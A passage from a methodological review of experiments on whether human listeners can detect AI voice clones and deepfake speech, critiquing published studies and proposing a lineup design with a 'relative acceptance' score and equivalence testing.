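| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 67% | 39% | 0.73 | −0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic voices | 81% | 41% | 1.30 | −0.38 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | 62% | 58% | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Lavan and colleagues, combined experiment | Clones | 72% | 70% | 0.13 | −0.65 |
| Müller and colleagues, 2021 game | 13 systems | 73% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
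| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 138 systems | 64% | 29% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The table leaves out the generic voices in Lavan and colleagues' combined experiment because the published d′ for them, 2.93, is probably a mistake. Listeners called 72% of the human voices and 39% of the generic voices human, which implies a d′ of about 0.86.

The last two rows don't fit Müller and Choong's account very well. Players who had only become more suspicious would have answered "fake" more often to every kind of clip, and so would have caught more fakes. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.21 and only the criterion had moved, a fall to 64% on real clips would have come with a rise to about 80% on fakes, but accuracy on fakes slipped. Players mainly became worse at telling real clips from fakes. With the new sensitivity and no bias toward either answer, they would have scored about 68% on both, so suspicion accounts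 for less than half of the 8.6 points lost on real clips.

Even that much suspicion is uncertain, because the real clips differed between the two years. In 2021 they all came from ASVspoof 2019, a collection that researchers use to test detection software. In 2026 they came from a later ASVspoof collection, from LJSpeech, and from In-The-Wild, which consists of clips of celebrities and politicians taken from online videos. Compression, echo or background noise could make an online video sound suspect, and players may half expect a clip of a politician to be fake. Less natural-sounding real clips would lower accuracy on real clips without changing accuracy on fakes, which is close to what happened.

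Müller and Choong have published every judgment along with the source of each clip, so anyone can check whether the drop is concentrated in one collection. A better test would play the 2021 clips to new listeners. Until someone does that, the finding that people have come to distrust real speech is plausible but unproven.

### Letting listeners learn during the test

Players in both games learned the right answer after every clip. This feedback can help people learn to recognize patterns in particular systems' output, an advantage the target of a phone scam doesn't have. In 2026, accuracy was 67% over players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15 rounds, and it leveled off after about 20. Part of that rise may reflect weaker players quitting, since only 136 people were still playing at round 50.

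Differences in practice also complicate the comparison between the years. The researchers excluded anyone who played fewer than ten rounds in the 2021 game, but in 2026 they excluded only those who played fewer than five. Players averaged about 32 rounds in 2021 and 20 in 2026. Having less practice may explain a little of the 2026 group's lower score, but probably not much, because the whole benefit of practice is around four points.

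Deliberate training has achieved little more. Mai and colleagues found that playing examples of deepfakes beforehand helped only slightly, and the 12 minutes of labeled stories in Yang and colleagues' experiment did not reliably improve sensitivity. Sun and colleagues report that a short course on cues such as pitch, pauses and audible breath reduced undergraduates' "unsure" answers and improved their accuracy on clips they had been unsure about. Since listeners do learn something, a researcher testing a clone should withhold feedback until the end and check whether answers to the first few clips differ from later ones.

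### Choosing which fakes to play

When a study tests fakes from several systems, the average detection rate depends on which systems the researchers chose. The 2021 game used 13 systems from the 2019 collection. Players spotted the output of one system more than 99% of the time, but mistook the output of two advanced text-to-speech systems, built on Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, for real speech nearly half the time. Detection rates also varied in the 2026 game, where players caught 86% of the fakes from the newer ASVspoof collection, 75% of those from older text-to-speech designs, 66% of those from systems that generate speech token by token as a language model does, and 61% of those from commercial services.

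Barrington and colleagues' listeners also recognized 61% of their ElevenLabs clones. The match is partly luck, given how different the experiments were, but 61% is a better guide to commercial cloning than the overall 71%. People still catch fakes about as well as they did in 2021 when the mixture includes many older systems, but they do worse on the kinds that an impostor would be likely to use.

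The way the game chose clips also affects the average. To avoid wasting rounds on obvious fakes, the software chose systems more often if they had fooled more players. By the published formula, a system that players caught 55% of the time would come up about twelve times as often as one they caught 99% of the time. This is a sensible way to learn about systems whose fakes are hard to detect, but it makes the overall accuracy on fakes depend on the sampling rule as well as the listeners. The rule lowers the average whenever a new system proves difficult.

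The baseline for human accuracy also differs between two papers covering the same 472 players and 14,912 rounds. Müller and colleagues reported 80% in 2021, whereas Müller and Choong give 72.8%. Neither paper explains the difference, but perhaps the earlier figure gave each system equal weight and the later one gave each round equal weight.

Results for a single system are easier to interpret, provided that the researchers name the version and the date, but these results become outdated. Lavan and colleagues ran their experiments in October 2024, and Barrington and colleagues published in March 2025, so we can't infer from either study how well the cloning services of late 2026 would perform.

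### Discarding the bad takes

Cloning software sometimes produces glitches, mispronounced words or the wrong accent. Lavan and colleagues checked their clones for obvious flaws and regenerated any clip in which a flaw overlapped with the speech. Malinka and colleagues went further with their WhatsApp message, removing noise, cutting out rough sounds and adjusting the pitch by hand. Listeners in such experiments judge the software's output after a person has screened or edited it.

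Whether discarding failed clips is a fault in a study depends on the threat. Lavan and colleagues point out that anyone trying to deceive people would also discard failures, and this is true of someone preparing a voicemail or a fake leaked recording. But an impostor who converts his voice during a call can't redo a bad output. Researchers could cover both cases by recording how many clips they rejected and playing some listeners the first output for each sentence, flaws included.

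### Cleaning up the human voices

Lavan and colleagues treated the human recordings in the same way as the clones, because cleaning only the AI clips would have biased the comparison. They removed background noise and breaths, trimmed silences, and chose recordings without obvious reading mistakes. But the cleaning may have made the real people sound less human, because it removed real breaths from their recordings and only imitated ones from the clones.

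Participants in San Segundo and colleagues' study said they used cues including breathing, pauses and laughter. Barrington and colleagues' listeners named breathing and background noise among their most common clues that a voice was real. In that experiment, six recordings were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real, and they contained background noise, the click of an opening mouth, and several "ums" and "ahs".

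Both studies used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but d′ was about 0.73 for Barrington and colleagues, who left the breaths in, and 0.10 for Lavan and colleagues, who cleaned them out of the recordings. The cleaning could explain some of this difference, but so could Barrington and colleagues' use of unscripted speech and the much smaller amount of audio they gave the cloning software. Breaths may also be less informative than listeners believe. Among Barrington and colleagues' listeners, the worst-performing fifth mentioned breathing as often as inflection, while the best fifth relied mostly on inflection. Separating these explanations would require playing the same voices to different groups with and without the cleaning.

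### Differences in the recordings

If the real clips come from one kind of recording and the fakes from another, listeners can tell them apart without attending to the voice. Detection software has done this with the ASVspoof 2019 collection, where the length of the silence around the speech was a strong clue to whether a clip was fake. In the 2021 study, software that used the silence reached 95% accuracy. After the researchers trimmed the silence, a stronger detector performed about as well as people did.

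People can take similar shortcuts. In a trial run, Malinka and colleagues noticed that the deepfake message, played through loudspeakers, had different background noise from the messages the narrator spoke directly. They added a constant low rumble to all five messages to hide the difference. In the 2026 game, some of the fakes were sentences from old novels such as *Jane Eyre*, while some of the real clips were public figures talking in online videos. A player could learn to associate a style of speech or a type of microphone with real or fake clips.

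Barrington and colleagues saved all their clips in the same file format and at the same sampling rate and evened out the volume, but their listeners still mentioned background noise 79 times when explaining their answers. The researchers measured the noise and found no significant effect on performance, so the listeners seem to have relied on a cue that did not help them. Müller and Choong, describing the work of Warren and colleagues, likewise say that preconceptions about noise and accents mislead listeners.

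Passing every clip through the same simulated telephone line would remove most of these differences, but it might also hide defects in the clone. The Lancaster test therefore varies voice quality and line quality separately. Its 201 recordings are spread evenly over three levels of each, with line quality ranging from telephone to studio, to show whether a poor line makes a poor clone harder to detect. The listener's equipment has a similar influence. Malinka and colleagues' participants picked the fake 92% of the time with headphones and 81% with loudspeakers, although people who use headphones may differ in other ways.

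### Using one recording session for everything

In an identity test, the sound of the recording can give away the answer even if every clip has the same format. Barrington and colleagues' speakers apparently recorded all their answers in one sitting, so each clone came from a recording with the same microphone, room and mood as the real clip it was compared with. Cloning software imitates its reference recording and may copy some of the room's echo along with the voice, so a listener who answers "same" may be responding partly to the echo.

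In the pairs of different people, by contrast, the speakers had recorded themselves in different places on different equipment, which gave listeners an additional reason to answer "different". Both effects make the task easier, which is probably one reason these listeners made far fewer mistakes with real voices than Tang and Groh's did.

The effect on the clone's 83% is less clear. The shared room probably raised it, but clean and consistent recordings may also have made it easier to hear where the clone differed from the speaker. A fairer test would clone the target from one recording and compare the result with another, made on a different day with a different microphone. Each pair of real clips from the target should also include one from each session. For pairs of different people, the researcher can record both speakers with the same equipment or make sure that the room changes as often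 in matching pairs as in non-matching ones.

### Opinion scores and similarity ratings

Developers of speech systems mostly use ratings instead of yes-or-no questions. The most common is the mean opinion score, an average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. Xie, Tian and colleagues (2021) used it to rank competition entries in *The Multi-Speaker Multi-Style Voice Cloning Challenge 2021*. Listeners rated speech quality from 1 (completely unnatural) to 5 (completely natural). For speaker similarity, they could play two clips of the real speaker before rating the clone from 1 (a totally different person) to 5 (exactly the same person).

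One team scored 4.17 for quality and 4.15 for similarity when it had 100 recordings of each target. With only five recordings, its quality score was still 4.09, but its similarity score fell to 3.22. The speech still sounded natural but had lost much of its likeness to the target, which a quality score alone would not have shown.

The meaning of 3.22 is much less clear. The listeners may all have thought the voice was somewhat like the target's, or some may have been sure it was the target while others were sure it was not. The difference would matter a great deal to an impostor. The scale also doesn't specify how different a "somewhat" different person is, so one listener may give a 3 to a voice that another would give a 4.

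Ratings also depend on the other voices in the experiment. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners the same question about the same 40 human recordings, which got an average realness rating of 64.0 among generic AI voices and 57.6 among clones. When listeners had to choose between "human" and "AI-generated", they labelled these recordings "human" 81% of the time among generic voices and 62% among clones. Either the obviously artificial voices made the real ones sound better or the convincing clones made listeners doubt their judgment. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by testing it beside worse ones.

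Bakkouche and colleagues tried to make listeners use the rating scale in the same way. On every trial, listeners rated six versions of a sentence from 0 to 100. One was a human recording, and another was an "anchor", a deliberately bad example that should get the lowest score. In the similarity test, the anchor was a different speaker. The researchers excluded people who repeatedly rated the anchor above 0. Fixing the ends of the scale makes scores more comparable between listeners, but the middle is still undefined.

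One of the six versions shows why ratings in the middle of the scale are hard to interpret. The researchers took real recordings and cut the pitch variation to 30% of its natural level. Listeners rated these as not significantly more similar to the original speaker than clones from two open-source systems, even though they were recordings of that speaker. The listeners were partly rating how expressive the speech was. British listeners also gave lower similarity ratings to real recordings of an American than to real recordings of British speakers, so a clone of the American could score lower than a clone of a Briton without being a worse copy.

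In this experiment, the ratings of ElevenLabs speech and human speech did not differ significantly, but only 27 people remained in the similarity test, and with so few a moderate difference can easily go undetected.

Scores calculated by software are also unreliable. Malinka and colleagues combined three automatic measures, including one of similarity to the speaker, into a single quality score for deepfakes in Czech and Slovak. The score barely predicted whether people would be fooled. When listeners heard each fake beside the real recording, they identified 88% of the fakes in the lowest-scoring group and 85% of those in the highest.

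## Putting a cloned voice in a lineup and scoring the choices

Before AI could copy a voice, researchers used lineups to test whether human mimics could fool people. *The imitated voice* (Schlichting and Sullivan, 1997) used a professional impersonator's imitation of a well-known Swedish politician and eight other voices. Four groups of listeners heard lineups that might or might not contain the voice they were looking for. Two groups tried to find the politician, one from memory and the other after hearing a recording of him. The third group heard the imitation and the fourth heard the impersonator's natural voice before trying to find the same speaker. Listeners could tell the politician from the imitation when both were present, but in the worst case the imitation led to misidentification 100% of the time.

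The two results are compatible. A listener who hears both the real voice and the imitation can choose the better match. When the listener hears only the imitation, as in a fake phone call, they have to decide whether it is close enough.

### Carl Bildt and the cake recipe

The politician was Carl Bildt, a former prime minister. A later Swedish project used imitations of him to test whether the subject of a speech affects who listeners think is speaking. In *Who knows Carl Bildt?* (2003), Zetterholm, Sullivan and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 254 Swedish listeners. Each first heard an impersonator imitating Bildt and tried to remember the voice. Of these listeners, 130 heard him give a political speech, and the other 124 heard him explain how to bake a cake. They then heard 54 short clips and said whether each was the voice they had tried to remember. The clips came from six men delivering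 the political speech: the real Bildt, the impersonator in his natural voice and four foils.

The imitation was not in the lineup, so a "yes" to Bildt was a mistake that showed the imitation had worked. The researchers counted these mistakes as hits when they calculated d′. Among listeners who said they knew Bildt's voice, d′ was 2.66 after the speech and 1.79 after the cake recipe. Among those who didn't know it, the values were 1.18 and 0.85. Few listeners recognized the impersonator. When his natural voice was the target, d′ was slightly negative for people who had heard the speech, partly because their many "yes" answers to Bildt now counted as false alarms.

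People who knew Bildt were easier to fool, probably because they took the imitation for Bildt and then listened for the voice they remembered. People who didn't know him had only the imitation to compare against, and the real voice matched it less well.

The project's final report, Sullivan's *Identification of "imitated" voices*, concludes that expectation mattered most in whether listeners accepted an imitation. *Detection of imitated voices, who are reliable earwitnesses?*, by Eriksson, Sullivan and colleagues, also found that topic had an effect. Older listeners were less convinced by the imitations, particularly the one on the unexpected topic, while listeners' dialect, gender and hearing made no significant difference.

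The evidence that expectation affected listeners is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The imitated speech had the same text as the clips in the lineup and the cake recipe did not, so people who heard the speech could compare the same words in both voices. That might explain some of the difference. d′ also fell among listeners who didn't know Bildt, although Zetterholm and colleagues argue that the topic influenced only those who did. Only 46 listeners didn't know him, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in how much d′ fell.

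The experiment also lacked a recording of the real Bildt explaining how to bake a cake. If listeners had heard one and failed to pick him out of the lineup, the cause would have been the unexpected topic, not the quality of the imitation. Sullivan says it is an open question whether a perfect imitation could overcome an unexpected topic. A researcher could find out by recording the target saying the unexpected words, since the real voice is equivalent to a perfect imitation.

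Accent can also mislead listeners. The project found that people failed to recognize speakers who switched from one of their native dialects to another. Listeners could therefore fail to recognize the target in a clone that flattens the target's accent, even if it reproduces the timbre well. Some users of commercial services have complained about this flattening.

Among listeners who didn't know Bildt and had heard the cake recipe, one foil drew 34% of all "yes" answers, nearly as many as Bildt's 37%. Because d′ pools the false alarms for every wrong voice, it hides this preference. *Why Foil 4?* (Zetterholm, Eriksson and colleagues, 2003) compared that foil with the imitated voice and found no conclusive similarity that would explain the preference. The imitation may have suggested to these listeners a type of voice that both men had, rather than Bildt's in particular.

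A mimic's natural voice may also resemble the target's. *Robustness of Spectral Moments* (Eriksson, Cepeda and colleagues, 2004) tested software that identified speakers from a single recurring syllable. It attributed three of five samples of Bildt's voice to the impersonator's natural voice, and three of five samples of the impersonator's natural voice to Bildt. The software made many other mistakes, so this is weak evidence that the two men sound alike, and few listeners confused them. Still, an imitation deserves credit only for sounding closer to the target than a naturally similar voice does. Measuring that requires a soundalike, another real person whose voice resembles the target's.

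### Where the clone goes

In the Bildt experiments, listeners learned the imitation and were then tested with the real voice. With an AI clone, the same design would show whether someone who got a fake call might later pick the voice's innocent owner out of a police lineup. To test whether a clone passes for the target, researchers have to reverse the order, so that listeners already know the target's voice when they hear the clone in the lineup.

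| Design | What it measures | Used to test AI clones? |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners learn the clone, then hear a lineup with the real target | Whether people would blame the target for what the clone said | No, only human mimics |
| The clone replaces the target among the foils | Whether the clone passes when the real voice is absent | No |
| The clone and the target are in one lineup | Whether listeners prefer the real voice when they hear both | No, only human mimics |
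| A soundalike replaces the target | How often listeners accept a similar but wrong voice | No |
| Listeners hear pairs of clips and answer "same" or "different" | Whether a clone and a real recording seem to have one speaker | Yes |

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that puts an AI clone in a lineup with foils, so the lineup designs are proposals when applied to AI voices.

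Putting the clone and the target in one lineup is the strictest test, because it makes even small differences between them noticeable. It would suit a studio that wants to mix cloned lines with an actor's own recordings. But it is a poor measure of fraud risk, because victims seldom have the real voice to compare. Scoring each voice by its share of all picks is also misleading. If 60% of listeners recognize the target's voice and the clone is perfect, each of the two will get about 30% of the picks, and both will look unconvincing. A better measure is the clone's share of the two voices' combined picks, which would be about half for a perfect clone.

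If the clone replaces the target in the lineup, listeners can't compare the two, which is closer to what happens on a fake call. But the clone's pick rate is hard to interpret on its own, because listeners sometimes fail to pick the real person and sometimes pick a stranger.

### What researchers have done with pairs

Pairs of clips can provide the same comparisons without foils. Barrington and colleagues used six kinds of pair, including pairs of clones. The median listener answered "same" to 100% of pairs with two clones of one speaker and to 0% of pairs with clones of two different speakers. So clones of the same speaker sounded consistent, and the clones did not all sound alike. When listeners rejected a pair of a real clip and its clone, the clone probably had a stable voice that differed slightly from the target's. This would help a fraudster who calls twice sound like the same person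 both times.

Tang and Groh chose the source of their clones more carefully. For 400 of the real pairs in their benchmark, they matched a fixed reference recording of a celebrity with a second recording of the same person. They then gave the second recording to a cloning service to make the matching clone. Listeners therefore compared the reference with either the second recording or its clone, and the clone could not sound closer to the reference by copying the acoustics of its room or microphone.

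"Accuracy" is ambiguous in experiments on pairs, because a clone and its original may or may not count as the same speaker. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Accurately Clone Dysphonic Voices?*, Bottalico, Nudelman and colleagues cloned six healthy voices and six with dysphonia, a disorder that makes the voice rough, strained or breathy. They report that accuracy fell sharply when one clip was real and the other AI-generated, especially for the healthy voices, because those clones often sounded strikingly like the speaker. This explanation makes sense only if "different" was the right answer, whereas Tang and Groh count "same" as right for such a pair. A very good clone would therefore produce low accuracy in one experiment and high accuracy in the other. Reporting the percentage of "same" answers avoids the confusion.

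Comparing voices in pairs also has the weakness of any yes-or-no question, since a listener can answer "same" just because the clone has roughly the right age, sex and accent.

### Matching a clip and remembering a voice

Listeners can compare the voices in a lineup with a clip they have just heard or with a voice they already know. Tang and Groh's listeners heard the reference clip, a second of silence, a beep, another second of silence and then the comparison clip, so they hardly had to remember anything. Some of Schlichting and Sullivan's listeners did not hear the politician first and had to recognize his voice from memory.

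Matching and recognition tasks may favor different clones. In a matching task, listeners can compare fine details of pitch and timbre, including some that have more to do with the recording than the speaker. Someone recognizing a friend has no recording to compare and relies more on how the friend usually talks, so a clone with excellent timbre and bland intonation could do well at matching and badly at recognition. Evaluators should therefore keep results from the two tasks separate, and they need a recognition test to support a claim that a clone would fool someone's family.

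Training listeners on a new voice falls between the two. In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* (2024), Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues taught 25 people the voices, faces and names of four men until they could identify them 97% of the time on average. In a brain scanner, the participants then heard a real clip of one man followed by 12 test clips, and decided whether each was the same person. They were right 87% of the time when the test clips were real and 69% when they were clones. The clones came from an older kind of voice conversion, so the 69% is weak evidence of how well listeners would do with current systems.

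As a control, participants also heard the same recordings in other blocks but judged whether the words matched. They were right about 90% of the time for real clips and 89% for clones, so the clones were about as easy to understand. A lineup study could check this too by adding a few questions about what the speakers said.

Participants rejected clones of the right man nearly 30% of the time and accepted clones of the wrong man about as often. The conversion had made the four speakers sound more alike. A researcher who counted only how often participants accepted clones of the right man would have missed this.

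### Three lineups that differ in one voice

The proposed test uses three versions of each lineup. Every version has the same foils, the same text, the same instructions and a "none" option. Only the designated voice changes:

1. In the real-voice lineup, it is a recording of the target that listeners haven't heard before.
2. In the clone lineup, it is the clone, saying the same words.
3. In the soundalike lineup, it is another real person who resembles the target, again saying the same words.

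The real-voice lineup measures how often listeners recognize the target under these conditions, which is the best a perfect clone could be expected to do. Surprising words or a short clip can make even the real voice harder to recognize. The soundalike lineup measures how often listeners accept a voice that only resembles the target's. It also serves as the target-absent lineup, since the correct answer is "none".

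No listener should hear two versions of the same lineup, because they would recognize the foils and the designated voice would stand out. With at least three targets, the researcher can rotate the versions across groups of listeners. One group hears the real voice of speaker A, the clone of speaker B and the soundalike for speaker C. A second group hears the clone of A, the soundalike for B and the real C, and a third hears the soundalike for A, the real B and the clone of C. Every listener and every speaker then contributes to all three conditions, so a cautious listener lowers all three pick rates instead of one.

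Lineups for different targets need different foils, or listeners will learn which voices keep coming back. As usual, software shuffles the positions for each listener, and listeners don't find out until the end that some voices are AI-generated.

A fourth version, with a clone of the soundalike, can show whether listeners avoid the target's clone because it sounds odd or because it doesn't sound like the target. If the cloned soundalike gets far fewer picks than the real soundalike, listeners are avoiding synthetic speech regardless of whose voice it copies. This effect may be small, since in Tang and Groh's pairs, listeners accepted a clone of the wrong person about as often as a real recording of the wrong person. It could be larger in a lineup, where the clone would be the only synthetic voice among nine.

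### Relative acceptance

The three pick rates can be combined in one score:

relative acceptance = (clone − soundalike) / (real − soundalike)

The score is the clone's advantage over a soundalike, a similar voice belonging to someone else, divided by the real voice's advantage over the same soundalike. A clone that does no better than the soundalike scores 0, and one that does as well as the real voice scores 1.

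In a hypothetical example, listeners pick the real voice in 60% of its lineups, the clone in 48% and the soundalike in 12%. The clone's advantage over the soundalike is 0.48 − 0.12 = 0.36, and the real voice's is 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48. Relative acceptance is 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, so the clone has three quarters of the real voice's advantage.

The same rates give a d′ for each voice, with picks of the soundalike as the false alarms:

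real voice: z(0.60) − z(0.12) = 0.25 + 1.18 = 1.43

clone: z(0.48) − z(0.12) = −0.05 + 1.18 = 1.12 (before rounding the terms)

The soundalike contributes the same amount to both values, so it doesn't affect the 0.30 difference between them. It provides a zero point, without which nobody could tell whether 0.30 is a small part of the real voice's advantage or nearly all of it.

The clone's 48% is easy to misread. A newspaper might report that the clone failed to convince most listeners, although the real person convinced only 60%. Nor does a pick rate of 48% always mean the same thing:

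| Real voice picked | Clone picked | Soundalike picked | Relative acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 12% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 48% | 12% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 48% | 12% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 48% | 40% | 0.40 |

In the second row, the listeners struggled to recognize anybody and picked the clone almost as often as the target. In the third, they knew the target's voice very well, and the clone fooled only about half of them. In the last row, they picked a stranger with a similar voice nearly as often as the clone, so most of the clone's picks aren't evidence that it impersonated the target well.

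The same formula works for published experiments on pairs, with the rate of "same" answers in place of the pick rate. Barrington and colleagues' median rates of 100% for the real voice, 83% for the clone and 11% for the wrong voice give a score of 0.81. Tang and Groh's average rates of 69%, 59% and 26% give 0.77. The clones' acceptance rates differed by 24 percentage points, but the scores are close because each clone is compared with the real and wrong voices from its own study. This closeness could be a coincidence. The studies used different cloning services, and medians and averages are not strictly comparable. The wrong voices also differed, since Barrington and colleagues used the speaker that software rated most similar, while Tang and Groh used another celebrity of the same gender, age bracket and accent group.

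A clone scores higher when the soundalike is easier to tell apart from the target. In the first example, replacing the soundalike with someone nobody picks would raise relative acceptance from 0.75 to 0.80. A very close soundalike who got 30% of the picks would lower it to 0.60. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that used the same method to find soundalikes. Using several soundalikes for each target keeps one unusual voice from determining the result.

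### When the ratio becomes unstable

If listeners can barely tell the real voice from the soundalike, the denominator is close to zero, and small chance differences can change the score a lot. Suppose 100 people hear each version, and 50 pick the real voice, 48 the clone and 40 the soundalike. Relative acceptance is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80. If four fewer people had picked the real voice, it would be 0.08 / 0.06 = 1.33.

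Neither number means much. Listeners didn't reliably distinguish the target from the soundalike, so their choices can't be used to measure where the clone falls between the two. The researcher should first check that listeners pick the real voice clearly more often than the soundalike. If the confidence interval for that difference includes zero, the researcher should report the three rates without the ratio and improve the lineup with longer clips or listeners who know the target better.

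The score is imprecise even when the lineup works. With 100 separate listeners for each version, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.75 in the example runs from about 0.5 to just above 1, so the data fit both a mediocre clone and a perfect one. With 400 listeners per version, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The interval has to account for uncertainty in both the top and bottom of the fraction. One way to do this is to resample the listeners and speakers thousands of times and recalculate the ratio each time.

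A score above 1 or below 0 is usually noise, but it can reflect a real difference. Listeners might pick a clone more often than the target if the target was hoarse or read untypically when recorded, and the software produced something closer to how they remember the person. A clone with the wrong accent, for instance, can also do worse than the soundalike. Cutting such scores off at 0 or 1 would bias the average across speakers, so it is better to leave them as they are.

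### Foil picks and "none" answers

Relative acceptance uses only the picks of the designated voice, but the other answers help explain why a clone fails. Suppose listeners pick each of two clones 48% of the time. For the first, 42% answer "none" and 10% pick a foil. For the second, these figures are reversed. Most listeners who rejected the first clone thought that nobody in the lineup was the target. Most who rejected the second chose a foil as the closer match, which suggests that the clone had lost whatever was distinctive about the voice, or that listeners were guessing. The real-voice lineup helps separate these two explanations, since guessing would produce many foil picks there too.

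How foil picks are treated can change d′ considerably. Smith and colleagues left out listeners who picked a foil when the target was present. Their target-absent lineups had no designated innocent suspect, so they divided the false alarm rate by the number of voices, a common practice in eyewitness research. Suppose that in a nine-voice lineup 45% of listeners pick the target when he is present, 45% pick a foil and 10% answer "none", and that 90% pick somebody when he is absent. Dividing 90% by nine gives a false alarm rate of 10%. Counting every listener gives a d′ of about 1.2. Leaving out those who picked a foil when the target was present raises the hit rate to 82% and d′ to about 2.2.

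For clones, every listener should count. There is no need to divide by nine because the researcher chooses the soundalike in advance, so the false alarm rate is just how often listeners pick that voice. The average pick rate of the foils is still worth reporting, since it shows whether the soundalike was harder to reject than an ordinary foil. If everyone picked at random from a nine-voice lineup, each voice would get about 11% of the picks, so the 12% in the worked example would suggest that the soundalike wasn't especially close.

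The ordinary formula for d′ was designed for a yes-or-no decision about one stimulus, but a listener in a lineup compares several voices and can reject them all. Signal detection models made for lineups describe this decision directly. In a simple version, each voice gives the listener some sense of a match with the target. The strength of that sense follows a bell curve centered on zero for the foils and on a higher value, d, for the designated voice. The listener picks the voice with the strongest match if that match exceeds a threshold, and otherwise answers "none". A computer then searches for the values of d and the threshold that best reproduce how often listeners pick the designated voice, pick a foil or answer "none".

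Such a model makes lineups of different sizes comparable. If listeners always have to pick somebody, they will choose a clone with a d of 1.5 over a single foil 86% of the time, but over eight foils only 53% of the time, even though the clone is equally good in both lineups. The model also distinguishes clones that listeners pass over for a foil from clones that they reject outright, which the ordinary d′ cannot do.

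The simple version of the model can fail because it assumes that all foils are equally tempting. In the Bildt experiments, one foil attracted a third of some listeners' "yes" answers. Researchers can give each foil its own value, but this requires more data. For a small study, the three pick rates and a full table of the answers each voice received are more trustworthy than an elaborate model.

### Listeners and speakers as samples

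Repeated answers from the same person aren't independent, so 1,000 answers from a few people are weaker evidence than 1,000 answers from different people. The median listener in Tang and Groh's benchmark completed 14 trials, but the ten most active listeners supplied 30% of all the judgments. If those ten were unusually trusting, they would skew the average.

A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each listener a personal tendency to accept voices (a random effect) and treating the listeners as a sample from a larger population. In Barrington and colleagues' model of answers to pairs from one speaker, replacing a real clip with a clone cut the odds of a "same" answer by about 63%. The gap between an average listener and one a standard deviation more reluctant to say "same" was about three quarters as large as the effect of the clone.

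Speakers need random effects too, since some voices are easier to recognize and some are easier to clone. Bottalico and colleagues found that listeners spotted AI versions of dysphonic voices more readily than those of healthy ones, apparently because the software had smoothed out the disorder. The response criterion can also depend on who is speaking. *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* reports that listeners were biased towards answering "same" for pairs of young or female voices. Barrington and colleagues, however, found fewer "same" answers for female speakers than for male ones. Their model covered only pairs that came from one speaker, so the female voices could have been harder to recognize, and this could have outweighed any bias towards "same". Either way, the sex and age of the speakers in a study can affect its results.

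Barrington and colleagues had 220 speakers, but their model included random effects only for listeners and for the ten batches of clips. It didn't account for some speakers' clones being much better than others', so the published margin of error around the clone's effect is probably too narrow. This is unlikely to be a serious problem with so many speakers, but it could change the conclusion of a study with three or four.

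The statistical model for a lineup study should use the designated voice's type (real, clone or soundalike), the listener's general readiness to pick, and how recognizable the speaker is to predict whether the listener picks that voice. It should also let the gap between clone and real voice vary from speaker to speaker. Without this term, a cloning system that works perfectly for half the speakers and fails for the rest would look moderately good for everyone, and the analysis would overstate how precisely the average is known.

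### Why more speakers can matter more than more listeners

Suppose that the gap between the real voice and the clone averages 12 percentage points but varies between speakers, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A researcher can collect 1,000 answers for the real voices and 1,000 for the clones. If these are spread over four speakers, the standard error of the average gap is about 7.8 points. Spreading them over 40 speakers reduces it to 3.2. Doubling the number of answers while keeping four speakers would only reduce it to 7.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from which four people the researcher cloned.

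The standard deviation of 15 points is invented but plausible. In Tang and Groh's benchmark, the share of listeners who accepted a clone ranged from none to all across the 400 pairs, and most listeners rejected the clone in 26% of them. Only about ten people judged each pair, so some of the spread is due to chance, but much of it is not.

Research on voices has often used few speakers. The Bildt experiments had one target, and Roswandowitz and colleagues had four. *Identifying unfamiliar voices* (Pautz, McDougall and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earwitness research for generally using only one or two targets, because a result may then depend on one distinctive voice. Studies use few targets because each one requires new recordings, a clone, a soundalike and a set of foils, whereas recruiting another listener online costs only a few dollars. But a study of one speaker supports a conclusion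 only about clones of that speaker.

One speaker can be enough. If a court wants to know whether a particular clone passes for a particular singer, the result doesn't have to apply to anyone else, so the researcher should spend the budget on listeners and on several clips from the same clone. A claim about a cloning service needs many speakers because it covers people who were not in the experiment.

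Pautz and colleagues calculated that 45 listeners in each condition would give them an 86% chance of finding at least moderate evidence for a medium-sized effect, but only a 31% chance for a small one. They accepted this because a small effect would have made little practical difference to police procedure. Someone who wants to claim that a clone is as good as the real voice can't accept such a low chance of detecting a small effect, because the claim is that any difference is small.

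### Testing whether a clone is as good as the real voice

Finding no statistically significant difference between the real voice and the clone does not show that they are indistinguishable, though people often make this mistake. In the worked example, with 100 listeners for each version, the gap between 60% and 48% is not significant at the 5% level (p is about 0.09). Yet the best estimate is that the clone convinces a fifth fewer listeners than the real voice. The experiment was too small to establish whether the two differ, and a smaller one would have been even less likely to find a significant difference.

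An equivalence test requires evidence that the voices are equally good. Before the experiment, the researcher decides how large a gap would be too small to matter, say 10 percentage points. The clone counts as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. This requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie between −10 and +10, which is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the example, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 23.5 points, so the clone fails the equivalence test even though the ordinary test didn't find it significantly worse.

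One of the two tests is enough to check whether the clone is at least as good as the real voice, because that doesn't require ruling out that listeners pick the clone more often.

If listeners really pick each voice 60% of the time, the test needs about 410 independent answers per voice to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence to within 10 points. The margin could instead be set as a relative acceptance of at least 0.9. In the worked example, that would allow a gap of only 4.8 points and require more than four times as many answers.

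These figures apply only if the clone works equally well for every speaker. If the gap varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 15 points, a study with four speakers can't be expected to pass, however many listeners it has, because its 90% interval would extend more than 12 points to either side of the average. Even with unlimited listeners, a study would need about 20 speakers to have an 80% chance of passing. With 40 speakers, it would need about 800 answers for each voice, or 20 per speaker.

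Even then, the result would only be an average across speakers. A service could pass if its clones beat the real voice for some speakers but failed badly for others, so the researcher should publish the three pick rates for each speaker along with the overall score.

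## Choosing the other voices in the lineup

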